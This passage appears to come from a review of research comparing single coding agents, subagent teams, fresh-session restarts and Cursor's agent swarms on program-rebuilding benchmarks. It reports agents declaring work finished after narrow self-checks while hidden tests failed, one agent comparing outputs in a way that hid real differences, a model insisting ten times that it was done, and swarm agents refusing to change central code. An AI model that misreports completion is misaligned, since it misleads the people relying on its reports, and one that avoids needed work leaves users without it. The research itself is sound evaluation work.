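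Averaging over 30 tasks removes much of this noise, but the measured difference between two identical systems would still vary by around 1.6 points from one experiment to the next, so the 1.2-point gain with GPT-5.6 Sol could be luck. The two rounds together are stronger evidence. The average gain was 2.2 points, and the team was ahead on 22 of the 30 tasks. If the designs were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about one in sixty experiments, so the gain is probably real but small.

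In the second round, the leads started 331 subagents, and only two wrote any of the finished program's code. Nearly all the others ran the original program and reported how it behaved. GPT-5.6 Sol followed Cognition's single-writer rule almost perfectly without being told to, and the user paid mainly for extra checking.

### Stopping after a passing check

On ProgramBench, subagents helped more on hard tasks, so Lyu and colleagues studied 16 of those. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 56.4% alone and 8.8 points more with subagents. To find out why the single agent did worse, they read 17 of its runs on seven of the tasks. Every one ended soon after one of the agent's own checks had passed, although many hidden tests still failed.

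The agent's checks were too narrow. For skeema, a database management tool, it never connected its version to a working database. It tried two of the commands on unreachable addresses and confirmed that the original and its version printed the same connection error. For gittype, a typing-practice program, the original sent error messages and ordinary output through separate channels, but the agent's version sent both through the ordinary channel. The agent merged the two channels before comparing the programs, so their outputs looked identical. Sending errors through the wrong channel caused 56 to 75 failures among the hidden tests that both team runs passed.

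If the single agent's problem was too little checking, telling it to check more should help. Lyu and colleagues added a sentence to its prompt requiring it to list all of the original program's commands, options and input formats, run them and record the results before writing any code. The agent also had to check every recorded behaviour before finishing.

The clearest example is atlas, a tool that manages the structure of databases:

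| Model | Design | Score in each run | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | One agent | 50.4%, 45.0%, 46.7% | $2.20 |
| | One agent, added sentence | 75.3%, 74.7% | $3.80 |
| | Team | 76.3%, 77.3% | $31.00 |
| **GPT-6 Sol** | One agent | 70.2% | $3.50 |
| | One agent, added sentence | 72.8% | $1.60 |
| | Team | 79.1% | $9.70 |
| **GPT-6.1 Sol** | One agent | 87.9%, 88.5% | $4.70 |
| | One agent, added sentence | 88.5%, 88.3% | $5.00 |
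| | Team | 89.5%, 91.4% | $11.70 |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, one agent averaged 47%, the team averaged 77%, and one agent with the added sentence averaged 75%. Adding the sentence raised the cost by $1.60, and using the team raised it by $28.80. Repeated runs of the same setup differed by at most 5.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains over 47%.

Three other tasks (gittype, broot and skeema) showed the same pattern. Across the four, the team scored an average of 21.1 points higher than the single agent, and the single agent with the sentence scored 21.3 points higher than without it. A run cost $2.75 for the single agent, $7.90 with the sentence and $28.80 for the team. Both gains were much smaller on the remaining hard tasks. Over all the scored tasks, the sentence raised the score by an average of 6.7 points.

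It is less clear that the team won by checking more. Lyu and colleagues counted the commands that ran both the original and the agent's version on the same input. The median was 15.3 for the single agent, 23.5 with the sentence and 17 for the team. The team may have covered more of the program with about as many comparisons as the single agent, since each subagent could investigate a different part, but the count does not show which parts were compared.

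These runs failed in almost the opposite way to the looping agents that Liu and colleagues described. A supervisor looking for repeated edits would have found nothing wrong with the atlas runs, because the agent was making progress and its last check passed. The agent didn't need a second agent to correct it either, since the same model found most of the missing behaviour when told to look for it. But it did have two kinds of outside help, both much cheaper than a team of agents. People who already knew how such runs fail told it to look, and the original program showed it the right answers.

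### Three generations of one model

Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 16 hard tasks with two later models:

| Model | One agent's score | One agent's time | Gain from subagents | Gain from the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 32 min | +8.8 | +6.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | 19 min | +6.0 | +0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | 67 min | +2.8 | −1.5 |

GPT-6.1 Sol worked twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol before it stopped, and the sentence no longer helped. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the newest model already checks about as much as the tasks require.

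The gain from subagents did not fall as widely as these averages suggest. On atlas, gittype, broot and skeema, it fell from 21.1 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.1 with GPT-6.1 Sol. On quinn, it went from a gain of 18.4 points to a loss of 28.4. But on the other eleven tasks, it rose from 3.4 to 5.6 points on average. Most of these figures come from one or two runs, so the rise could be noise, but the gain on those eleven tasks shows no sign of disappearing.

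The two later models also used their subagents differently. With GPT-6.1 Sol, subagents wrote between 42% and 72% of the final code on the four tasks where Lyu and colleagues measured this. They were now building parts of the program, so letting a single agent work longer might not replace them. Sharing the writing also carries the risk Yan warned about. On quinn, one subagent added a module that made every request wait 30 seconds, and the team scored 68.4%, compared with 96.7% for the single agent.

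A newer model therefore removed most of the loss on tasks where its predecessor had stopped far too soon. Teams still had a smaller advantage on other hard tasks, at nearly three times the cost.

### Where the added sentence failed

The remedy did not work in a different harness. Lyu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol in dsh, an open-source harness from DeepSeek, on atlas, gittype, broot and skeema. The single agent again stopped early, after 13 to 20 minutes, and averaged 60.9%. With the sentence, it averaged 57.5%. They ran each task only once with the sentence and once without it, but the gain in Codex had been about 21 points, and a gain that large would almost certainly have shown up on at least one of the four tasks.

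NL2Repo has no original program to run, so the sentence there told the agent to check every example in the document before stopping. On four hard tasks, this made things much worse:

| NL2Repo task | One agent | Team | One agent, told to check every example |
|---|---|---|---|
| boltons | 69.7% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| deepdiff | 49.9% | 59.7% | 36.6% |
| deslib | 48.5% | 54.9% | 28.0% |
| jinja | 75.2% | 66.4% | 28.2% |

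Every run with the instruction scored below every run without it on the same task. One jinja run scored zero because the agent left two copies of the library in its folder, which made the library impossible to install. Lyu and colleagues don't explain the other losses. Perhaps the agents concentrated on the documented examples and neglected the rest of the library.

The team beat the single agent on three of these four tasks, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on having an original program to compare against. Most real projects also lack an original, and for them the study doesn't provide a prompt instruction that would let a single agent replace a team.

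### The same tests on Claude Code

Lyu and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code on ten random tasks from each benchmark, once per setup. On ProgramBench, it scored 90.7% alone and 95.5% with subagents, at 3.1 times the cost. Nearly all of the gain came from three hard tasks, where it scored 12.6 to 18.6 points higher with subagents. On six of the other seven, the lead agent started at most two subagents, and the scores differed by no more than two points. Opus's subagents often wrote code, unlike GPT-5.6 Sol's.

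On NL2Repo, the team scored 90.5% and the single agent 94.4%. One task caused the whole gap. Its hidden tests used a file of helper functions that the agent had to write, and the team left out two of the functions. Without that task, the team scored 94.5% and the single agent 94.0%.

Cheaper subagents gave mixed results. On the nine ProgramBench tasks where every setup has a score, an Opus lead with Haiku 4.5 as the default subagent model averaged 95.6%, compared with 95.5% for the all-Opus team, and cost about two thirds as much. But on the tenth task, the Opus and Haiku setup cost $160 and produced no working program. Counting that run as zero would lower its average to 86%.

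Opus 5.5 also sometimes stopped too soon. On atlas, it stopped after an hour with 81.7%. It reached 91.1% when Lyu and colleagues had it continue to four hours, and 91.5% with the probing sentence. But another plain run on atlas worked for the full four hours without prompting and scored 91.7%, so whether the model stops early can vary between runs of the same task.

Stopping early hurts only if the agent could have done more. Another model, MiniMax-M3, stopped working on delta, a program that displays differences between files, after 10 to 40 minutes with a score of about 25%. When told to continue, it replied that it was finished ten times in a row, and its score did not improve.

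*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* covers more tasks and products, comparing Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code with and without subagents in 2,124 runs on 354 tasks. Subagents helped most on long tasks and often made no difference or did harm on short ones. Runs with subagents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens as single-agent runs, similar to the Illinois figures.

Teams of agents seem to do better than single agents when time is limited. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) compared one Claude Code agent on Opus 5.5 with a system of four such agents, giving each two hours to rebuild two hard ProgramBench programs, ctags and pandoc. The four agents passed about 50% more tests than the single agent, a gain of 19 and 20 percentage points. But four agents working for two hours can cost up to four times as much as one.

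### A purpose-built team on all 200 tasks

Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test on ProgramBench, reported in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*. They built their own harness, in which a lead agent could start up to five workers, and ran it three times on all 200 tasks. The main model was again GPT-5.6 Sol, but at medium reasoning effort, so the agents did far less work per task than those of Lyu and colleagues, who used a much higher setting.

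| Design | Score | Cost per task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, task only | 52.1% | $0.24 | 1.9 min |
| One agent, told to plan, build and verify | 57.7% | $0.38 | 2.5 min |
| Sol lead, Luna workers that only explore and plan | 60.1% | $0.40 | 3.7 min |
| Sol lead, Sol workers that only explore and plan | 63.4% | $1.12 | 4.7 min |
| Sol lead, Sol workers at every stage | 63.1% | $2.29 | 9.5 min |

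The second row supports the Illinois finding, since longer instructions alone added 5.6 points for 14 cents. But they did not help Claude Opus 4.7, which already worked much longer than Sol and scored 51% without them and 49% with them.

The third row is a rare case of a team winning at almost equal cost. Cheap workers explored the original program, the stronger lead wrote all the code, and the score rose by 2.4 points for two extra cents. The average over 200 tasks varied little between repeated runs, so this gain is unlikely to be noise. Luna subagents did not help in the Illinois study, where the lead got no instructions about when to use them, and they lowered the score when they wrote code in Samway and colleagues' system.

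Exploration helps on ProgramBench because the agent has to discover what the program does. Each exploring worker ran the original program about seven times, so more workers brought back more information. On Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 Python libraries that come with an outline of the code and all the tests, workers that wrote code helped most. But the set is small, and Sol already solved 12 of the 16 tasks perfectly.

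Samway and colleagues found the largest gains on easy tasks, whereas Lyu and colleagues found them on hard ones, probably because their single agents did different amounts of work. Samway and colleagues' single agent stopped after about 20 tool calls and two minutes, so even an easy program still had behaviour that a few more minutes of exploration could uncover. Lyu and colleagues' agent worked for 39 minutes on average and often scored above 90% on easy tasks, so only the hard ones left much to gain.

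Lead agents can also stop too soon. In one version of Samway and colleagues' system, the lead kept working while its workers ran, and it often acted on partial results or ended the task before the workers had finished. With only brief instructions, these teams scored about 6 points lower than teams whose lead had to wait. The gap disappeared when the instructions told the lead to collect every report first.

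## Runs of many hours: stalled progress, fresh sessions and broken code

An agent that stops after half an hour has little time to get stuck, so in the third part of their study, Lyu and colleagues kept agents working until a fixed time budget ran out. Each time an agent declared its program finished, it received a message with the time remaining and a request to keep comparing the program with the original and fixing the differences.

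They used three hard ProgramBench tasks: delta, the difference viewer; lightningcss, which shrinks the style sheets of web pages; and solar, a compiler for the smart-contract language Solidity. A single agent could work for up to 20 hours. A team normally had four hours, because it spent several times as much per hour. Its lead had instructions to use up to 20 subagents aggressively and to give each one its own module. A run that had passed eight hours ended early if it had gained almost no tests in the last two. The results with GPT-5.6 Sol were:

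| Task | Design | Final score | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **delta** | One agent | 75.2% | 20.0 | $260 |
| | Team | 91.5% | 8.5 | $1,201 |
| **lightningcss** | One agent | 77.1% | 18.2 | $435 |
| | Team | 77.7% | 4.0 | $269 |
| **solar** | One agent | 66.4% | 8.4 | $128 |
| | Team | 46.0% | 4.0 | $73 |

On delta, the team had reached 84.0% by the time it had spent $260, almost nine points ahead of the single agent at equal cost. On lightningcss, the two were about level at equal cost, and on solar the single agent led at every budget. The pattern was the same with GPT-6.1 Sol. At equal cost, its team finished 10.3 points ahead on delta, 1.4 ahead on lightningcss and 6.7 behind on solar. But the single agent took between 20 and 47 hours to spend what the team spent in four.

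Most of these figures come from one run per design. Lyu and colleagues chose delta because subagents had helped most on it in their earlier runs, so the gap there is probably larger than usual.

### How a single agent stalls

On delta, the single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 706 of the 949 hidden tests after 10.5 hours and 714 after 20. By the sixth hour, its program's output matched the original on all 34 examples supplied with the task. After that, it had no outside sign of what was still wrong, so it began to invent its own inputs. After about 12 hours, it wrote a generator that produced 500 random cases in eight made-up programming languages, and it spent most of the remaining time fixing differences on cases like these.

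Each cycle of editing and testing raised the number of hidden tests passed by an average of 0.69 in the first six hours and 0.006 in the last six. Many of the remaining failures involved features such as submodules, navigation and blame (which shows who last changed each line), and the agent hardly ever ran inputs on those features again. In the hotel example, the equivalent is an agent that matches every sample invoice, then spends a day testing random guest names and never tries a group booking.

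GPT-6.1 Sol stalled on the same program in a similar way. After 8.2 hours, it passed 776 tests, and its notes listed one open item, syntax highlighting (the colouring of code). In the next hour, 52 of its 55 comparisons with the original were about highlighting, which accounted for only one of the 173 failing tests. Six hours later, it still passed the same tests.

Opus 5.5 in Claude Code stayed at 74.8% on delta for almost five hours of an eight-hour run while writing about 2,800 more lines of code. It gained its last 3.6 points from a three-line fix to a label, which it made after it had declared the program finished for the first time and received the message to continue.

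These runs got stuck because of what the agent chose to work on. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent kept finding and fixing new differences, unlike the agents Liu and colleagues described, which repeated their edits. A rule that counts repeated tool calls would therefore have missed the problem.

Better feedback can be enough to prevent this. On sqlparse, a Python library from NL2Repo, Lyu and colleagues gave the agents 93 of the 461 hidden tests and scored the runs on the other 368. After four hours, the single agent reached 86.7% and two teams reached 86.1% and 87.0%. Without the visible tests, single agents had averaged 71.5% and teams 82.0%. This was only one task, but the visible tests raised the single agent's score by more than using a team had.

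### Handing the same code to an empty conversation

Lyu and colleagues tested whether the long conversation itself was holding the agent back. They took the single agent's code after 8 to 12 hours, when progress had slowed, and continued from it in two ways. In one, the agent resumed its old conversation and relied on compaction. In the other, which they called a chain of fresh sessions, a new agent started on the same files with an empty conversation, and the researchers cleared its context every three hours.

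The fresh sessions were ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons (three tasks, each with two models). If clearing the context made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 64. The early lead was usually small, between 0.3 and 0.7 points with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Fresh sessions kept a clear lead over the resumed session only with GPT-6.1 Sol on delta. The two fresh sessions read the notes and the manual and wrote new comparison scripts. Within an hour, they had gained 19 and 48 tests and compared 37 and 22 features, while the resumed session had compared 6. Starting with an empty conversation closed most of the gap between the resumed agent and a team that had started from scratch. When each design had spent $153 in total, the resumed agent stood at 82.5%, the two chains of fresh sessions at 91.7% and 89.3%, and the team at 90.1%.

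Lyu and colleagues judged the final scores to be close in the other five comparisons. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the chains on delta and lightningcss did finish three to four points above the original conversations. This is weak evidence of a lasting gain, because those chains had about four more hours and two runs of the same design can differ by three to eight points.

To find out whether subagents add anything beyond a fresh start, the researchers also handed the same code to new teams. The table shows the points gained from there with GPT-5.6 Sol:

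| Task | Score at handover | Chain of fresh sessions | New team, at the chain's cost | New team, at its end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delta | 74.7% | +3.6 | +5.9 | +8.6 |
| lightningcss | 75.7% | +5.5 | +3.2 | +4.5 |
| solar | 66.4% | +5.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 |

At equal cost, the chain and the team scored within 2.3 points of each other on every task, and the team was ahead on two of the three. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the team ended about 1.5 points below the chain at equal cost. The delta row leaves out a second team, whose program no longer built at the end. But the teams gained their points within three hours instead of twelve.

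A fresh session also loses whatever the old one kept outside the files it inherits. On ProgramBench, an agent's first build overwrites the original program, which is lost unless the agent has saved a copy. The earlier agents had saved copies outside the project folder, but the researchers at first handed over only that folder. In 4 of 11 handovers, the new session then overwrote the only original it had for comparison, and the researchers had to restore the copy and repeat those runs.

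Lyu and colleagues don't know why an empty conversation helps. They compare it to a random restart, which a search program uses to leave a region where every small step makes things worse. Lost information doesn't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's stall on delta. The harness compacted that conversation 15 times, and every summary included the exact invented case the agent was working on. Compaction may therefore have helped preserve the agent's narrow focus.

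### Modules and wider checking

Fresh sessions did not close the gap on delta with GPT-5.6 Sol, where single agents, whether resumed or restarted, all stayed 5.5 to 8.7 points below the team at equal cost. Lyu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to modularity, meaning how finely a program is divided into files and functions. The single agent wrote all 7,728 lines of its program in one file. The team wrote simpler functions and split its program into 22 files, the largest with 12% of the lines. Delta's human developers used 76 files.

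This explanation fits some other results. Where the single agent wrote modules, as GPT-6.1 Sol did on lightningcss and solar, the team's lead was small or negative. But GPT-5.6 Sol wrote lightningcss as one file and still finished about level with the team. Across 20 tasks with runs of ordinary length, the team's lead was almost unrelated to how many more files it had written than the single agent (a correlation of 0.10).

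A control experiment on delta also weakens the explanation. The researchers gave a single agent the team's instruction to split the work into modules and test each one, but no subagents. It averaged 57.6% after four hours, compared with 54.1% for an ordinary single agent and 67.9% for the team, so the instruction accounted for about a quarter of the team's lead.

The team also checked far more of the program in the first hour, comparing 74 of delta's 85 features with the original, while the single agent compared 31. The single agent eventually checked most of the rest, but often too late or with too few inputs. For example, it tried merge conflicts (places where two people changed the same lines) after about 90 minutes, mostly on sample files that contained one ordinary conflict. At the end, it passed 5 of the 20 hidden tests for this feature, and the team passed 18.

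This could explain the team's lead just as well as modules do, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Both are also changing with newer models. At equal cost, the typical single agent wrote one file with GPT-5.6 Sol and 21 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Edits that broke working code

The team got 46.0% on solar partly because its lead broke code that had worked. The lead added an error check to the part of the compiler that reads every input. The check rejected any string followed by a line break, and in Solidity every line that imports another file ends that way. The lead then ran 27 tests, which all passed because each used a single-line program. About twenty minutes later, the lead added a second faulty check to another shared part of the compiler.

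Lyu and colleagues call it a coupling break when an edit to code that many features share makes the program reject valid inputs to some of those features. Such edits caused 15 of the 22 breaks they could trace in team runs and 15 of the 27 in single-agent runs. In 14 of the 15 team cases, the agent ran tests after the edit, but none of those tests used an input that the new code rejected.

Teams lost more to broken code than single agents did. With GPT-5.6 Sol, teams permanently lost 14.4 tests per hour, while single agents lost 1.4. Teams do more work per hour, but probably not ten times as much, so the extra work probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Two of 30 long team runs ended with a program that did not build, compared with none of the 38 single-agent runs.

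Poor communication between agents explains little of this loss. Only 6 of the 15 coupling breaks in team runs involved code written by subagents, and those 6 accounted for 20 of the 359 tests the teams permanently lost. On solar, the subagents were idle for two hours while the lead added both faulty checks, so the team was effectively a single agent then.

The 20-point deficit on solar also overstates the usual damage, because the lead agent stopped after 2.3 hours and the harness failed to send it the message to continue. Two other team runs ended at 54% and 57%, still below the 63% to 65% that the single agent reached late in its run. These two runs had broken less, and most of the gap came from tests they had never passed.

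The researchers then gave the broken solar code to four new sessions, two with a single agent and two with a team. All four wrote their own test programs with several lines, ran into the faulty check within 4 to 38 minutes and corrected it. The single agents gained 8.5 points on average and the teams 10.4. An agent that starts with an empty conversation can repair a fault that its predecessor tested and approved.

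Other faults did come from dividing the work. Lyu and colleagues ran an extra case on lua, an interpreter that reads and runs Lua code. The lead agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Most of the libraries only have to respond when the core calls them, and these passed a few tests that the single agent's version failed.

Lua's coroutine library, however, lets a function pause and continue later, so it needs access to the core's record of which functions are running. The debug library needs the same access. The lead hadn't provided it, no subagent added it, and no agent wrote the debug library. As with the rounding rule in the eight-agent invoice teams, no agent was responsible for providing this access. Of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed, 69 depended on it. The single agent scored 94.5% after four hours and the team 90.1% after two.

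Opus 5.5 suffered less from such faults. In Claude Code, one agent had eight hours and a team had four:

| Task | One agent, 8 hours | Cost | Team, 4 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delta | 78.4% | $94 | 81.3% | $217 |
| solar | 81.3% | $102 | 91.5% | $167 |

The team won even on solar, where its score rose by ten points when the lead merged two parts that subagents had written. But the team cost about twice as much, and each result comes from one run. In six shorter pairs of runs, the team had two hours and the single agent four, which brought their costs closer because the team spent about 1.8 times as much per hour. The team averaged 70.5% on delta, compared with 66.5% for the single agent, and 69.6% on solar, compared with 71.4%, so neither design had a clear advantage. Lyu and colleagues didn't try fresh sessions with Opus.

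### Context rot outside the Illinois study

*Context rot* is the decline in a model's work as its conversation grows long. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that current harnesses handle it badly. Some compact the conversation only when the context is nearly full, after old and mistaken text has already influenced many steps. Others compact at regular intervals and may interrupt a subtask and discard something the agent still needs.

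*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a benchmark in which coding agents in long conversations reread files, repeated failed tool calls and wrote redundant summaries. These symptoms resemble those of Liu and colleagues' stuck runs. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), coding agents worked for tens of hours without a set task. After a few hours, compaction alone was not enough, and the agents often fell into idle loops. Starting a new session every hour helped, with a warning five minutes earlier so that the agent could update its notes. The paper gives no figures for the improvement.

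Long contexts may not be the reason agents fail more often on longer tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied both the number of steps in a task and the length of the context. Success fell as the number of steps grew. Padding the context with extra text did not make the decline steeper, but shortening the context did. At the measured rates, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time at 2 steps would succeed about 41% of the time at 32 steps with its natural context, and 20% with a shortened one.

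These tasks involved many decisions that depended on earlier ones, so a summary could easily drop something that a later step needed. A coding agent with an empty conversation can recover much of what it has lost from the code and by running the program again. In other work, a restart may lose more. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested long data analyses and reset the code environment, including the data and variables that the agent had prepared, but not the conversation. This helped runs that had been going badly and hurt those that had been going well.

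### Harnesses that restart the agent

Developers had built restarts into their harnesses before the Illinois study measured them. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes an attempt to have Claude build a copy of the claude.ai website. With compaction alone, Claude either tried to build everything at once and ran out of context in the middle of a feature, or saw in a later session that much of the site existed and declared the job done too early.

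Anthropic's harness splits the work into separate sessions:

1. The first session writes a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing, together with a progress file and a script that starts the website.
2. Each later session begins with an empty conversation. It reads the progress file, the history of changes and the feature list.
3. It starts the website and checks that the basic functions still work.
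4. It builds one unfinished feature and marks it as passing only after careful testing.
5. It saves its changes and updates the progress file for the next session.

The feature list might also have helped the GPT-5.6 Sol agent on delta, because submodules and blame would have stayed listed as unfinished. The post reports no scores, so it doesn't show how much the harness helped. Practitioners use simpler versions of the same idea. Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working version in an evening with a short script and a file.

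Whether an agent needs restarts depends on the model. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work early when it judged that its context was running out, which the company calls "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix this because it didn't give the agent a fresh context, so restarts became essential. Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, so Anthropic removed the restarts and ran each agent in one continuous session. With Opus 4.6, the agent that wrote the code worked coherently for more than two hours without having its work divided into stages.

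That may not hold for longer runs. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model, had worked for more than eight hours when its conversation stalled on delta.

### Whether a restarted agent is still one agent

A chain of fresh sessions is not a single agent if that term means one model in one continuous conversation. Each session has its own conversation and receives the work through files, as the members of some teams do. But Anthropic notes that its two "agents" have the same instructions, tools and harness, and differ only in their first message. Only one session works at a time, so sessions can't make conflicting decisions in parallel, and none supervises another.

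The difference matters for Liu and colleagues' claim that a single agent is "inherently vulnerable". No agent detected that GPT-6.1 Sol had stalled on delta or gave it advice. A timer ended the conversation, and the same model started again with less information than before. If the chain of conversations counts as a single agent, the weakness was not inherent, because a change to the harness removed it. If it counts as several agents, the claim holds for one long conversation on that task, but the fix was still far simpler than adding a supervisor.

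Restarts had a clear lasting effect in only one of six comparisons, so they are not a general fix for stalls. Lyu and colleagues expect that clearing the context whenever the score stops rising would help a single agent on any long task. A harness in ordinary use has no hidden tests to measure that score, so it would have to restart on a schedule or look for a visible sign of a stall, such as an agent repeatedly testing the same few features.

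## Swarms of many agents on one large project

Lyu and colleagues' largest teams had one lead and up to 20 subagents. Cursor, which sells a coding tool with built-in agents, runs hundreds of agents at once on a single project and calls this a swarm. A swarm's workers all write code at the same time, which breaks the single-writer rule, so the system must handle the conflicting decisions that Yan warned about.

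### Cursor's browser

The swarm began as an attempt with one agent. Wilson Lin of Cursor asked Claude Opus 4.5 to plan a web browser, then kept telling it to continue. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the agent lost track of its work, often stopped to declare success and got stuck on difficult details. Liu and colleagues would have predicted this, but repeatedly telling an agent to continue is about the least help a harness can provide. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 later followed instructions better, but Lin moved to many agents because one would have been too slow to build a complete browser.

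In the first version, agents of equal rank claimed tasks in a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents wouldn't take the same task. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 of them worked about as fast as one to three. A deeper problem remained after the locks were removed. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, so work went on for long periods without progress.

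Separate roles solved most of this. Planners created tasks, and workers carried them out without talking to each other. When a worker finished, it sent its planner a report with its findings and concerns. Lin also tried an integrator, an agent that checked and merged all the changes, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Lin removed it.

This swarm ran for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works", according to Fortune (2026). The swarm still needed regular fresh starts to stop agents from drifting, which single agents also sometimes do on long runs.

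A developer known as embedding-shapes, annoyed by the publicity, responded by building a browser with a single Codex agent. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that after three days the agent had written 20,000 lines of code that displayed Willison's blog correctly except for one missing image. The developer steered the agent, whereas Cursor's swarm ran unattended, and a basic page renderer is a smaller goal than a full browser. But Willison had expected even a basic renderer to require an elaborate multi-agent harness and millions of lines of code.

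### A tree of planners and workers

In July 2026, Cursor tested a redesigned swarm on SQLite, a widely used database engine that the old swarm had struggled to rebuild. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes a design that works like this:

1. A planner splits the goal into parts. Planners never write code.
2. If a part is still large, another planner splits it again, so the tree of tasks grows wherever the project is complicated.
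3. A worker, usually on a cheaper model, carries out one small task and does no planning.
4. If two workers' changes collide, a neutral agent merges them.
5. Reviewers check the work while the run continues.

Lin argues for the tree because a single agent has to keep the overall goal, its current position and the details of its current task in one context, which Lin thinks is why long runs drift. In the tree, a planner's context never fills with code, and a worker can use all of its context for one task. Lin suspects that this division of context matters more than working in parallel, but didn't test it.

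The old swarm used Git, which makes agents wait for each other. Cursor replaced it with its own version control system, the software that records and combines everyone's changes. Lin says the new system peaks at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per second, compared with 1,000 per hour for the browser. The SQLite runs probably needed a far lower rate, since the one new run whose commits Lin reports made about 1,000 in its first two hours.

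Many agents working this fast produced failures that human teams rarely see:

| Failure | What went wrong | Cursor's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Split-brain design | Two planners, unaware of each other, built the same thing in different ways | Planners make the design decisions themselves and never leave one question to two branches of the tree |
| Contention | Two planners kept reversing each other's changes | Agents record decisions in shared design documents |
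| Merge conflicts | Workers overwrote each other's changes or gave up their own | A neutral agent merges the changes |
| Megafiles | Many agents added code to the same file until it slowed everyone down | Workers flag the file, and another agent splits it while the system blocks new changes |
| Ossification | Agents refused to touch central code that needed changing | An agent may break central code if it leaves a comment explaining why |

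The last remedy relies on the compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run. After an agent changes central code, everything that depends on the old version fails to compile. Each agent that gets one of these errors finds the comment and updates its own part.

The design documents use the same mechanism. In the hotel program, one document would hold the rule for counting nights, and the billing and refund code would each contain a compiler-checked reference to it. If two planners had written different rules, an agent called the reconciler would merge them, and the references would carry the merged rule to both pieces of code. This addresses Yan's objection more directly than a longer message would, because the decision stays in the code after the message is gone.

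Lin also tried several kinds of reviewer. Some saw a worker's full record, some only its output and some only the code, and some ran on different models. None caught everything, but they missed different faults. Two reviewers that each miss 40% of the faults would together miss only 16% if their misses were independent, but still 40% if they missed the same faults. Lin suspects the reviews did much to keep quality up, but gives no measurements.

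### Rebuilding SQLite

Cursor gave both swarms SQLite's 835-page manual and told them to write the database in Rust. The agents had no internet access, source code or tests. They also had no copy of SQLite to run, so unlike agents on ProgramBench, they couldn't compare their version with the original. But the models had probably seen SQLite's public source code in training. Cursor graded the results with sqllogictest, a suite of millions of database queries with known answers, which the agents didn't know about.

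The old and new swarms used the same models and had the same time. With the model Grok 4.5, they behaved very differently:

| Grok 4.5 | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | more than 70,000 in under two hours | fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages of code | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

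The old swarm had about one conflict per commit, and Cursor paused the run within two hours. Measured by commits, it would have looked 70 times as productive as the new swarm.

After four hours, the new swarms passed between 73% and 85% of the queries and the old ones between 11% and 77%. Every new swarm later reached 100%. The old swarm also eventually passed the full suite when Fable 5, a large Anthropic model, did the planning. But its engine took 64,305 lines of code, compared with 9,908 for the new swarm's. Cursor changed many things between the two versions, so the results don't show which of the remedies helped.

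A swarm can get a perfect score without rebuilding all of SQLite. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026) examines the one version that Cursor made public, about 200,000 lines from a run that used only Opus 4.8. It lacks a command-line program, an interface for programs written in C, and the file locks that let several programs use one database safely. These gaps wouldn't lower the score, because the test suite checks the answers to queries.

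### Strong planners and cheap workers

Cursor also varied which models did the planning and the work. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the costs from Cursor's chart:

| Planner and workers | Final score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 with Composer 2.5 workers | 100% | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 in both roles | 100% | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 with Composer 2.5 workers | 100% | $2,234 |
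| Opus 4.8 on its own | graded informally | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 in both roles | 100% | $10,565 |
| Fable 5 on its own | graded informally | $20,057 |

"On its own" probably means that one model filled both roles, since Lin also calls the GPT-5.5 run "GPT-5.5 alone". If so, all of these runs used more than one agent.

In the cheapest run, the workers used the vast majority of the tokens but cost only $411, while the planners cost the other $928. Lin concludes that few moments in a large project need a frontier model. Once a strong planner has made the design decisions and written detailed instructions, a cheap model can follow them. Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own model, so the company benefits if customers accept this conclusion.

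By The Decoder's own figures, the GPT-5.5 run cost 7.9 times as much overall as the run with an Opus 4.8 planner and Composer workers, mostly because it used 5.7 times as many tokens (14.7 billion against 2.6 billion). Its average price per token was only about 1.4 times as high. The Decoder nevertheless attributes the difference between the GPT-5.5 workers, which cost $9,373, and the Composer workers, which cost $411, almost entirely to prices. Opus 4.8 on its own is a better comparison for the effect of cheap workers, because the planner is the same model. The Opus-only run cost 3.8 times as much as the one with Composer workers, though nobody graded the Opus-only run properly.

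Choosing a stronger planner didn't save money. Fable 5 cost about twice as much per token as Opus but wrote far fewer planning tokens, so its planning bill was slightly smaller. But its workers used several times as many tokens as Opus's workers and must have cost more than $1,300. The shorter plans may have left them more to work out, but with one reported run per mix, the difference could also be due to chance.

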